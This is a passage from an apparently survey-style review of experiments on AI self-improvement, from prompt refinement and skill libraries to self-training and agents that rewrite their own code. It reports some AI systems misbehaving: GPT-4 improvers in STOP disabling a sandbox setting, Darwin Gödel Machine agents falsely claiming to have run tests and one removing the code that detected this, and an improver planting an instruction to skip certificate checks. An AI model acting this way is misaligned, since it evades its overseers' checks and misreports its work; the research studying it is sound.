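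Zhang and colleagues use the same three levels but call the second "weak RSI" and the third "strong RSI". They define a weak system as one that improves its performance within a fixed algorithmic framework. They put nearly all current language models and agents in this group, including Self-Refine and Reflexion, along with neural architecture search, whose search method never changes. Under these labels, a system can count as weakly recursive even if its improver stays the same.

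### Why refinement looks recursive

The main argument for counting refinement as a weak form of recursive self-improvement is that it has the same parts as a stronger loop. In the formula from the opening section, X can be a draft, Φ the criticism of it, and I the model with its prompts. The same formula describes a more ambitious system if X is a scaffold or a set of weights. Liu and colleagues make output refinement the first of their seven milestones. Chen, Wang and Qu cite Snell and colleagues, who found that using computing power for revisions and search can improve results more than using it for a larger model, and who called this "a critical step towards building generally self-improving agents". But a first milestone or a step towards such agents need not itself be a form of recursive self-improvement.

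Refined answers can also become training data, as the next section describes. The gain then lasts, but only because training has changed the weights. A model might also refine code that engineers use to train its successor. Unlike refining a poem, this could be part of a recursive process as *From AGI to ASI* defines it, in which AI helps with AI research and the resulting systems then help with further research.

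*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), whose system is described below, suggests thinking of a prompt as a language model's program. Self-Refine adds each draft and criticism to the prompt, so by this reasoning its improver does change from round to round. This is a fair reply to the objection that the improver stays the same, but the change also has to make the improver better. The experiments in the previous section suggest that it usually doesn't, since small models often did worse when they could see their own failed programs than when they started afresh.

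### What refinement leaves behind

Self-Refine does not make the model better at its next task. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) makes the same objection to reflection, which revises an answer within an episode but "leaves nothing behind".

Chen, Wang and Qu therefore classify both methods as bounded self-refinement. The label fits Self-Refine a little loosely, because the model evaluates its own work instead of relying on an outside evaluator. But the loop doesn't change how the model evaluates its work, so it isn't open-ended either.

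Chen, Zhu and Zheng offer a way to describe these methods without calling them "weak". They distinguish task-local corrections, which change only the current answer, from changes that affect later tasks, the improver or the evaluator. Self-Refine makes only task-local corrections. Other prompting methods make the second kind of change without updating any weights.

### Voyager's library of skills

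Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players collect materials and make tools from them. GPT-4 chooses the agent's tasks and writes a program to carry out each one. If a program fails, GPT-4 receives the error messages and the state of the game and revises the program, for up to four rounds. GPT-4 also judges, under a separate prompt, whether the task is complete. If it is, Voyager stores the program in a library with a description for finding it later.

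For each new task, Voyager retrieved the five most relevant programs and included them in the prompt. A new program could call the old ones, so a program for making an iron tool could use an earlier one for mining iron. Voyager therefore did more than improve individual answers, because each stored skill could make later ones easier to write.

To test the library, Wang and colleagues put Voyager in a new world with no possessions and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. It succeeded in all 12 attempts and took 18 to 21 rounds on average, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 and took 26 to 36 rounds on average. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which succeeded in four of 12 attempts with it and none without it.

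The evidence that the library made Voyager better at acquiring further skills is weaker. During the original exploration, Voyager took 21 rounds to make its first iron tool with the library and 29 without it, but its first stone tool took 11 rounds with the library and 9 without. These are averages over three runs that varied a good deal. Voyager also did not change its designers' procedure for choosing tasks and for checking and storing programs.

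### Can models write useful skills?

Many current agents use a similar library of skills. A skill is usually a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, which an agent opens when it seems relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such skills help on 87 tasks in areas such as science, finance and software engineering. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

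Li and colleagues also had three of the agents write their own skills before starting each task. Their pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, whereas human-written skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *SoK* (2026) reports that model-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average in an earlier release of the benchmark. Li and colleagues found that the larger loss occurred because agents sometimes never opened the skills they had written, writing them took effort away from the task, and some skills contained confidently stated errors.

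This is good evidence that a model can't improve itself just by writing advice in advance. It is weaker evidence about learning from experience, because the agents wrote their skills before trying the task, whereas Voyager stored a program only after running it.

A skill library could also become less useful as it grows, unless the agent gets better at searching it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the benefit of human-written skills dropped substantially when agents had to pick them out from irrelevant ones.

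### How Promptbreeder works

Promptbreeder revises the instructions that it uses to revise other instructions, which makes it the strongest early case for recursion by prompting. It uses three kinds of text. A task-prompt tells the model how to approach a problem, a mutation-prompt tells it how to rewrite a task-prompt, and a hyper-mutation prompt tells it how to rewrite a mutation-prompt. If P is a task-prompt, M a mutation-prompt and H the hyper-mutation prompt, the two kinds of rewriting are

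P′ = LLM(M + P)

M′ = LLM(H + M)

Here the plus sign joins two pieces of text, and LLM means the language model's response to them. For school maths problems, the process works as follows.

1. The researchers supply a one-sentence description of the task, a list of mutation-prompts and a list of general thinking styles, such as breaking a problem into smaller parts.
2. The model combines these at random to write a starting population of 50 units. Each unit has two task-prompts, which the model uses one after the other, and one mutation-prompt.
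3. The program picks two units and scores each by the share of 100 training questions that the model answers correctly with its task-prompts.
4. A changed copy of the winner replaces the loser. The program chooses at random from nine ways to make the change. Two of these produce a new mutation-prompt and immediately use it to rewrite a task-prompt.
5. The process repeats, typically for 20 to 30 generations, until the scores stop rising. The researchers then test the best unit on new questions.

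A mutation-prompt has no score of its own. It survives if the task-prompts in its unit do well, which favors mutation-prompts that tend to produce good task-prompts. But a useless one can also survive if its unit contains a good task-prompt that it didn't produce. Lenat's EURISKO had a similar problem with assigning credit, when a rule added its own name to other rules' discoveries.

### How far its gains went

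Google's PaLM 2-L model solved 83.9% of the problems in GSM8K with Promptbreeder's best prompt, 80.2% with the best prompt from OPRO, which uses a fixed instruction for rewriting prompts, and 60.5% with a carefully hand-written prompt. On a test of recognising hate speech, Promptbreeder scored 89%, compared with 80% for a simple hand-written prompt.

For hate speech, Promptbreeder's winning prompts were two long ones with definitions and criteria, while for GSM8K the winning prompt was just the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. Some of the gains therefore came from finding wording that happened to suit the model, not from better advice on solving problems.

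It is less clear that Promptbreeder got better at improving prompts. In one run on GSM8K, the most successful mutation-prompt was a request to summarise and improve an instruction, and it produced a better task-prompt 24% of the time. Apart from a spelling difference, its wording matched the hyper-mutation prompt, which the researchers had written. The second best, at 18%, was a request for short, simple sentences. It was not on the researchers' starting list, so the process did find some useful instructions of its own.

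Fernando and colleagues also compared how often different kinds of change led to a better task-prompt. Writing a new mutation-prompt from scratch did so 42% of the time, while revising an existing one did so 23% of the time. If the mutation-prompts had been getting steadily better, one would expect revising them to work better than starting again.

In short runs, switching off the mutation of mutation-prompts usually reduced progress. This shows that varying the mutation-prompts helps, but not that later ones are better than earlier ones. Testing early and late mutation-prompts on the same task-prompts would show whether they are. The hyper-mutation prompt, the scoring method and the overall procedure never changed, so the recursion went up only one level.

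### A skill for improving skills

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "meta-skill", a skill for improving other skills. An agent following it studies failed attempts, writes one or two new versions of a skill, tests them and sends them to a separate reviewer. Because the meta-skill is itself a skill, the agent can improve it in the same way. Each new version of the meta-skill gets a score based on how much it improves ordinary skills.

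Tao and colleagues then tested the original and revised meta-skills on 83 tasks from SkillsBench. They used GPT-6 Luna, whose weights never changed.

| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent before it starts | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Improved with the original meta-skill | 55.9% |
| Improved with the revised meta-skill | 60.7% |

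The original meta-skill was enough to roughly match human-written skills, which differs from the SkillsBench result. Models can write useful skills if they can test and revise them. The comparison with people is not quite even, because people wrote their skills independently of the benchmark, while Skill∞ tuned a skill for each task using feedback from automatic checks.

The last two rows matter more for recursion. Both versions of the meta-skill started from the same basic skills and could try at most four new versions of each, so this is close to a swap test. The revised meta-skill did 4.8 points better. One of the agent's changes was to accept a fix only if a trial run showed progress on the failure it was meant to solve. Revising the meta-skill used about as many tokens as improving 11 ordinary skills.

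The gain was uneven. Pass rates rose by 24 points in maths, which had only five tasks, and by 22 points in media production, but fell slightly in three of the eight areas. Tao and colleagues compared only the first and last versions, so the result doesn't show whether further revisions would bring equal or growing gains.

*Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports similar evidence. Its agents kept a memory of earlier attempts to improve their scaffolds and used it when they moved to a new benchmark or model. In coding, the memory improved results in nine of ten runs, by an average of 2.36 points, compared with runs that carried forward only the improved scaffold.

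### A robot that edits its own instructions

The results are less encouraging in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026). Yang and Xu gave a frozen language model control of a simulated robot arm and let it change only its own written rules and facts. The model kept a change only if the change improved its performance on practice tasks and made it no less safe. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the agent succeeded in 42 of 99 trials with its starting instructions and in 60 to 84 after learning, depending on the run.

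Most of the gain came from the first one or two accepted changes, and then progress stopped. The agent had mainly learned to fit more robot actions into each request to the model, which helped because each trial allowed only 14 requests. When Yang and Xu allowed 20, the advantage over the starting instructions roughly halved. The new instructions also lowered a different model's successes from 21 to 13.

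For comparison, Yang and Xu built a simple agent in the style of Reflexion that kept every lesson it wrote. Its successes fell from 42 to 24 after four rounds. The lessons had begun to name particular practice tasks and include measurements from particular scenes. So permanent reflections are not enough for lasting self-improvement, because the agent also needs a reliable way to reject bad ones.

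The main system could also rewrite its method for learning from failures. Its first rewrites were full of tips specific to this arm and brought no improvement. The researchers then added a rule that the method had to work for any robot, and one later rewrite did well enough to replace the original. In new runs, the revised method produced better instructions in all three attempts, compared with one of three for the original. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference (p = 0.15 on one set of test tasks and 0.10 on the other).

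### The methods compared

The table applies the four questions from the opening section. Only the last two methods revise their own instructions for making improvements.

| Method | Does the gain persist after the task? | Does it reach the improver? | Do gains hold up or grow? | Source of the evaluator's information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain-of-thought | No | No, there is no loop between attempts | Not applicable | None |
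| Self-Refine | No | No, apart from a longer prompt | They usually shrink | The model's own criticism |
| Reflexion | No, notes last only for further attempts at the task | In part, since notes guide the next attempt | They usually shrink | The environment, tests or correct answers |
| Voyager | Yes, in a library | In part, since old skills help to build new ones | Not tested | The game and GPT-4's judgement |
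| Promptbreeder | Yes, in prompts | Yes, but with little evidence that it gets better | They reach a plateau | Correct answers to training questions |
| Skill∞ | Yes, in skills | Yes, and the revised improver did better | Not tested over successive revisions | Automatic checks and a reviewer |

The steps in a single chain-of-thought bring the model closer to one answer without making it any better at the next problem. The process can still look recursive, because each written step makes the next one easier.

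### Which disagreements are about words?

The next table gives the answer that follows from each definition, although the researchers did not necessarily classify these systems themselves.

| Definition of recursive self-improvement | Self-Refine | Voyager | Promptbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI builds its successor without people | No | No | No |
| Chen, Wang and Qu: the criteria or machinery of improvement change, with no fixed outside evaluator | No | No | No |
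| Liu and colleagues: the mechanism of improvement is under revision | No | No, or only in part | Yes |
| *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*: a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, "weak" form: performance improves within a fixed framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The disagreement over whether Self-Refine is weakly recursive is almost entirely about words. Both sides can agree that its weights, permanent instructions and procedure stay the same, so no experiment could settle the question. But "weak" implies a difference only of degree, and a loop with a fixed improver would not become recursive if it ran longer or produced larger gains. It would be clearer to call refinement a component of recursive self-improvement, and to keep "weak" for systems such as Promptbreeder and Skill∞, which revise their improvers but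 have shown only limited gains from doing so.

Whether those revisions help is an empirical question, and Skill∞ provides good evidence that one did. To show that the gains compound, researchers would need to repeat the swap test over several generations and count all the resources used, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend.

Another factual question is how far a system can improve while its model stays frozen. According to Tao and colleagues, STOP's developers did not consider it full recursive self-improvement, because it never altered the language model. Tao and colleagues also accept that the gains from Skill∞ are limited by what a skill can express. Promptbreeder and the robot agent both reached a plateau, either because the frozen model limited them or because their improvers ran out of useful changes to try.

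## Experiments in which models train on their own output

The methods in the previous section left the model's weights unchanged, so any improvement had to fit into a prompt or a library of skills. When a model trains on its own best output, the improvement goes into the weights, where it can help with every later task, including generating the next round of training data. Errors go into the weights too, and engineers can't find and delete them as they could a bad line in a prompt.

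In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) call training on a model's own output self-improvement if it runs in a loop without continuous human supervision and each round builds on earlier ones. Their definition allows help from outside verifiers and other models. The experiments below differ mainly in how much of that help they use.

### STaR

In *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, learn to reason from its own reasoning.

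1. The researchers supply a large set of questions with answers but no working, and a few solved examples with working.
2. The model works through each question in the style of the examples.
3. A program keeps the working that reaches the correct answer.
4. Where the model failed, it tries again with the correct answer as a hint. The program keeps the successful attempts but removes the hint.
5. The researchers train the original model on everything the program kept, and the new model starts the next round.

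Without step 4, the model learns only from questions it can already solve, and progress stops when it solves no new ones. In an addition experiment, the model mastered sums of one length at a time without hints, but learned several lengths at once with them. With hints, its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round, and its overall accuracy on sums of up to five digits reached 89.5% after 16 rounds. A model trained on sums without worked steps reached 76.3%.

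On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% after 36 rounds without hints, but only to 10.7% after another ten rounds with hints. GPT-4 has since scored far higher.

The filter also let through some bad reasoning, because a random guess on CommonsenseQA is right a fifth of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues made the model's output more random to collect more correct answers, more bad reasoning reached the training data and the results got worse.

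### A model that grades itself

STaR relied on answers that people had supplied. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model judge its own responses to open-ended requests, which often have no single correct answer.

The researchers first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each later round, a separate, fixed model wrote new requests. Llama wrote four answers to each request and scored them out of five for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Training then made it more likely to write the highest-scoring answer and less likely to write the lowest-scoring one.

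When GPT-4 compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, it preferred the model's 9.9% of the time before any self-training, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of two answers rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Since the model's judgments guide its training, the loop improved, to some extent, the process that improves the model. Training the same model once with the earlier judge's grades and once with the later judge's would show whether the better judge also produced better training.

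Some of the gain may only reflect length, because the answers became more than twice as long and graders tend to prefer longer ones. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds.

Other researchers continued for longer. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred, adjusted for length in every row except the first.

| Method and model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
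|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | 15.4% | 20.4% | Not run | Not run |
| Self-rewarding, Llama 3 8B | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding, Llama 3 8B | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Model as judge, another version of Llama 3 8B | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% | Not run |

The second and third rows come from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). In the fourth round, ordinary self-rewarding gained only 0.6 points, while meta-rewarding, in which the model also judges its own judgements and trains on the better ones, still gained 4. The last row is from *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), which suggests that scores fell in the third round because every round used the same requests.

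### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own output only if something can pick out its better answers. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a system recognises good answers and how well it produces them. Without this gap, selection is no better than chance, and training reproduces what the model already does.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. Its own judge accepts all the right answers and rejects 40 of the 60 wrong ones, which leaves 60 accepted answers, 40 of them right. If the next model, trained on these answers, reproduces this mixture exactly, its accuracy rises from 40% to 67%. But all its remaining errors are of the kind the judge accepts, so the judge now accepts every answer and further rounds change nothing.

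An outside checker that also caught the convincing errors would accept only right answers, and in this idealised case accuracy would rise to 100%. The acceptance rate reaches 100% in both loops, so someone who saw only that rate could not tell them apart.

In real systems, a model that judges itself can make its errors worse. In a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues describe work by Tan and others on rewards based on a model's confidence, which most strongly reinforce the mistakes the model is surest of.

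The gap doesn't always require outside information. Checking that two numbers multiply to give a third is easier than finding them, and a vote among several attempts is often better than a single one. Chen and colleagues also cite a method that improved code generation without a verifier, by restricting how a model chose each token and then training it on the resulting samples. The restriction acts as a crude filter if it removes unlikely tokens and those are more often mistakes.

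Even a perfect checker is not enough, because the model must sometimes produce a good answer for the checker to find. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has only about a 1.6% chance of producing a correct solution to learn from in 16 attempts.

### Absolute Zero

A fixed set of problems eventually becomes too easy to teach a model much. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write programming problems and then solve them. The model had to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fit several example inputs and outputs. Running the programs provided a reliable check.

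The model earns a reward for each correct solution and for setting problems that it solves only some of the time. For example, it earns 7/8 for setting a problem that it solves in one of eight attempts, and 1/8 if it solves the problem in seven. It earns nothing for setting a problem that it always or never solves.

On coding and maths tests, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the larger two kept improving. The 7-billion-weight model's average maths score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it trained only on programs in this stage of training. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage, because all the models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

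Zhao and colleagues tested how much a model gains from learning to set its own problems, which bears on recursion because choosing problems is part of the improver's job. They trained one version only to solve problems, while the same model continued to set them without any reward for setting good ones. This version scored 45.4% overall, compared with 46.8% for the full method and 39.8% before training. Learning to set better problems, the more recursive part of the loop, therefore made a small contribution, adding 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 5.6.

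### How long reasoning became a habit

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a much larger training run, in which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on maths, programming and logic questions whose answers a program could check. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. It earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format.

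The training method, GRPO, subtracts the average reward for a question from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with positive scores and less likely to produce those with negative scores. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

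Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, so part of the gain came from having more room to reason. DeepSeek trained its final model, R1, from the same base model in several stages, and R1 scored only slightly higher, at 79.8%. DeepSeek added the extra stages mainly to make the model's answers more readable and to make it more useful for other tasks.

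R1-Zero learned to reason at length and check its work because doing so led to more right answers, although its training didn't directly reward either behavior. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, it began to reconsider earlier steps, and it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. It learned to criticize and revise its work as part of answering, without the separate prompts that Self-Refine needs.

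This behaviour built on what the base model had already learned. Guo and colleagues report that its training data included many web pages with mathematical reasoning, and some with answers by OpenAI's models. They avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks because a model can learn to score well with such a judge without giving better answers. They used one for general requests, but only in the last 400 steps of R1's final stage.

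SCoRe, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, trains a language model to correct its own answers. The model answers a question and then tries again without being told whether its first answer was right. If training simply rewards good answers, the model can learn to give its best answer first and repeat it. SCoRe therefore starts by improving the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. It then trains both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

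Before a Gemini model was trained to revise its own answers, a second attempt lowered its accuracy on competition maths from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, a second attempt raised it from 60.0% to 64.4%, mainly because the model changed far fewer correct answers to wrong ones. Training covered only one revision, so the result doesn't show whether a third or fourth attempt would improve accuracy further.

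### Collapse under a reliable reward

Training can also make a model worse even when the checker is sound. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained small Qwen models on programming problems with a pass-or-fail reward. In one run, a model with 7 billion weights went from solving 25% of problems on the first attempt to solving 81% in 50 steps. By step 200 its success rate had fallen almost to zero, although the problems and the reward had not changed.

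That was a single run, but the pattern recurred when Lin repeated the training from different random starting points, in ten stretches of 20 steps. Lin's explanation is that training first strengthens useful habits, then narrows the model around patterns that happened to earn rewards, which damages its general ability to write code.

At the end of the ten stretches, the 7-billion-weight model solved an average of 11.8% of the problems. This rose to 22.2% when Lin kept the best version from each stretch and stopped the next stretch soon after the point where the previous one had peaked. Using GRPO instead of the original, simpler training method gave 20.7%, but the model still finished each stretch about 17 percentage points below its peak.

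*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a coding agent whose average reward on unfamiliar tasks fell from 0.230 to 0.014 over 29 steps. The agent stopped using its tools and wrote commands as ordinary text, which did nothing. Soon nearly all its attempts at each task failed, so comparing them gave no useful signal, and a penalty for departing from the original model dominated the updates. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar collapse on a task the model almost never solved. The model ended up writing four tokens when the task required several lines of code.

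Some training runs avoid such collapses. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), two methods that used the results of running code kept improving, while one that used a learned judge collapsed after about 190 steps. R1-Zero also improved over thousands of steps. The outcome depends on the accuracy of the checker, the training method, and whether the model succeeds often enough to learn.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

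The term "model collapse" usually refers to the problem that arises when generated text replaces human text in training data. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text the previous one had written. Rare content disappeared first, and the output eventually degenerated.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers don't usually throw away their old data. In their experiments, models did not collapse when each one's output was added to the original data instead of replacing it. They also proved that, in a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's data replaces the previous round's, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value if all the data accumulates.

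Keeping the original data prevents decline, which is a good answer to the claim that generated data must ruin future models. But for a model to improve, something still has to select or correct what it generates. According to Chen and colleagues, nobody has established how much outside information this requires.

### The method in 2026

Chen and colleagues' survey includes 340 papers on training models on their own output, 69% of which appeared in 2026. One of the newest methods, on-policy self-distillation, uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given extra information, such as a worked solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's choice of each token. STaR's hints worked similarly, but in self-distillation the student gets guidance on every token instead of learning only from whole answers that passed a filter.

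In this method, a teacher that already has the solution tends to produce shorter, more direct text, and the student may copy this style without learning the reasoning. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that the basic version of the method consistently fails on models trained to reason at length.

Liu and colleagues place STaR, DeepSeek-R1, SCoRe and Absolute Zero in the second of their seven milestones, which covers training a model. In most of these loops the model improves, but people still design the training method. Chen and colleagues describe an industrial example in which repeated training preserved what a model had learned but accumulated no knowledge of how to run the next round. They think the most important open question in this area is whether verifiers can be trained in the same way, since a self-trained verifier might reinforce its own errors.

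### New ability or old ability?

A model that scores higher after such training may only have become more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. To check, researchers give the original and trained models many attempts at each problem and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran this test on two Absolute Zero models. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models did at least as well with many.

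An invented example shows how this can happen. The original model solves one problem in 5% of its attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 3% to 45%. With 100 attempts at each, the original model solves 81% of the problems on average, while the trained model solves only 50% because it can no longer solve the second problem.

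In Chae and colleagues' experiment, the trained models' disadvantage over many attempts was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that they lost anything. Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play can't produce solutions to which the original model assigns zero probability. This limit matters little in practice, because language models usually assign some tiny probability to almost any text. Whether a solution is likely enough to turn up during training matters more.

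Other evidence suggests that training can give models abilities they lacked before. Researchers at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* (2025) that models given much longer reinforcement learning solved some problems that their base models failed no matter how many attempts they had. STaR's model also correctly added many pairs of nine- and ten-digit numbers, though it had trained only on shorter ones. AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play, is the clearest case outside language models.

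The distinction also becomes less useful for long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time. Training has then given the model a practical ability it lacked, even though it could already do each step.

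## Experiments in which agents rewrite their own code or train models

In most of the training loops above, people designed the method and the model supplied only the data. Good expected machines to take over the design work. In the experiments that come closest to this so far, an agent rewrites its own code, makes its own model family cheaper to train, or trains another model without human help. Several have produced much better agents, but few researchers have tested whether those agents are also better at making improvements.

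### STOP: an improver applied to itself

STOP's improver prompts a language model for several new versions of a program and returns the one that scores highest. Zelikman's team applied the improver to its own code in four steps.

1. The researchers choose some practice problems, each with a scoring function and a poor first solution.
2. To score an improver, a program runs it on these problems and averages the scores of the solutions it returns.
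3. The improver receives its own code, with this average as the score to raise, and returns a new improver.
4. The new improver does the same to itself.

The original improver picked the best of several versions, but GPT-4 soon rewrote it to use established search methods, such as keeping a population of solutions and combining the best ones. Later improvers found better solutions to the practice problems, and one also beat the original on kinds of problem not used to develop it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open-weight Mixtral, did not benefit.

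A likely reason is that an improver is harder to rewrite than an ordinary solution. The language model that does the rewriting stays the same, so if it is bad at the task at first, it remains bad. This fits the idea that recursion helps only above some level of ability, but three models are too few to show where that level is, and the result doesn't show that gains accelerate above it.

In fewer than 1% of cases, GPT-4 wrote improvers that switched off a setting meant to confine the code they ran. The scoring function did not penalize this.

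### From proofs to benchmark tests

Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change is useful. Two systems named after it use tests instead. In Gödel Agent, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model can read and change the agent's code while the agent runs, including the routine that makes the changes. Gödel Agent did better than an earlier method for designing agents automatically. But according to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the two methods had different costs, so the comparison doesn't show that self-editing caused the better results.

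Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the other system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first contains only one, a language model with simple tools for running commands and editing files. The process then repeats these steps:

1. A program picks a parent from the archive. High-scoring agents have a better chance, as do agents with few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
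2. A model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests a new feature.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature.
4. The program tests the new agent on a set of coding tasks.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, while the first agent had solved 20%. These are real problems from open-source software projects, and an agent solves one if its changes pass the project's tests. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools, a record of earlier attempts, and a way to produce several solutions and choose among them.

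The language model's weights never changed, so all the gains came from the scaffold. Newer models have since scored well above 50% on SWE-bench with much simpler scaffolds.

### How much the recursion added

Zhang's team also ran two reduced versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In one, the first agent made all the edits, so the agent doing the editing never changed. The other had no archive, and each edit built on the latest version.

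| Version | Final score on SWE-bench |
|---|---|
| Full system | 50% |
| First agent makes all the edits | About 39% |
| No archive | About 23% |

The system gained about 19 points with a fixed improver and 30 when the improver could change. Removing the archive reduced the gain more than keeping the improver fixed did. This makes sense if a useful change sometimes lowers the score at first, since a system without an archive has to build on its latest version even when that version is a dead end.

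The 11-point difference suggests that agents that were better at coding also made better edits, but doesn't prove it, because the two versions soon had different agents to work on and one may have reached agents that were easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also point to evidence that a coding agent's score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The Huxley Gödel Machine, a later system, therefore uses the performance of descendants to guide its search.

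Coding skill may help an agent edit itself, but skill at another task, such as reviewing scientific papers, may not. Hyperagents, a 2026 extension of the Darwin Gödel Machine, addresses this by putting the agent that does the task and the agent that makes improvements in one program. The second agent can edit both, including itself.

An editable improver can also pass on mistakes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave Hyperagents coding tasks that used self-signed security certificates. The improver added a permanent instruction to skip the usual certificate check. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

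### Gaming the checks, and changing the evaluator

Some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine claimed to have run tests when they hadn't. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to have the system fix this. Their code added a marker to the record whenever an agent actually used a tool, and a program used the markers to detect false claims. One agent got a perfect score without solving the problem. It disabled the detector by removing the code that recorded the markers, although it had been told to leave them alone.

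Lenat had a similar problem with EURISKO and moved some code out of its reach. In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI teach itself?"), the technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) argues that hidden tests and private scores work better against cheating than instructions in a prompt. The experiment supports this, since the agent ignored an instruction of this kind.

A benchmark can stop being useful even when no agent cheats on it. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed evaluator can distinguish. Researchers at Cambridge, NVIDIA and Flower Labs therefore developed the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which improves its evaluators along with its agents. It is named after the biological idea that species must keep evolving to keep up with one another. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator*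 (2026) describes a loop, built on the Huxley Gödel Machine, in which some agents do the tasks and others score the results.

If the evaluator changes, a higher score may only mean that the marking has become more generous. To guard against this, the system checks each new evaluator against fixed labels from people or an objective test. In experiments with matched budgets, versions with evolving evaluators did better than versions with frozen ones.

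However, the labels were used to check only the evaluators, and the system's own grader was on the panel that scored its mathematical proofs. The evolved agent beat a human-engineered one when that grader was included, but scored 4.03 to the other's 4.08 when it was excluded, Chen, Zhu and Zheng report. So there is some evidence that changing the evaluator helps, but the claim that the resulting agent beats human engineering at proofs depends on letting the system help grade its own proofs.

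### AIDE²

In July 2026, Weco AI announced what it called the first evidence of recursive self-improvement. Its system, AIDE², has two loops, which the company's paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), describes in detail.

In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code and tries to raise its score. It writes new versions, repairs those that fail and develops the promising ones until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. The tasks involve training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for contest-style puzzles and improving other agents' scaffolds. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code, and a program tests the new agent on all the tasks. The new agent replaces the previous best one only if its average score is higher.

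This average comes from private data that the inner agent never sees, so exploiting a quirk in the visible score doesn't help unless the private score has the same quirk. The fixed budget also prevents an agent from doing better just by using more resources. The inner agents used Gemini 3 Flash, and the outer agent used the more capable Claude Opus 4.7.
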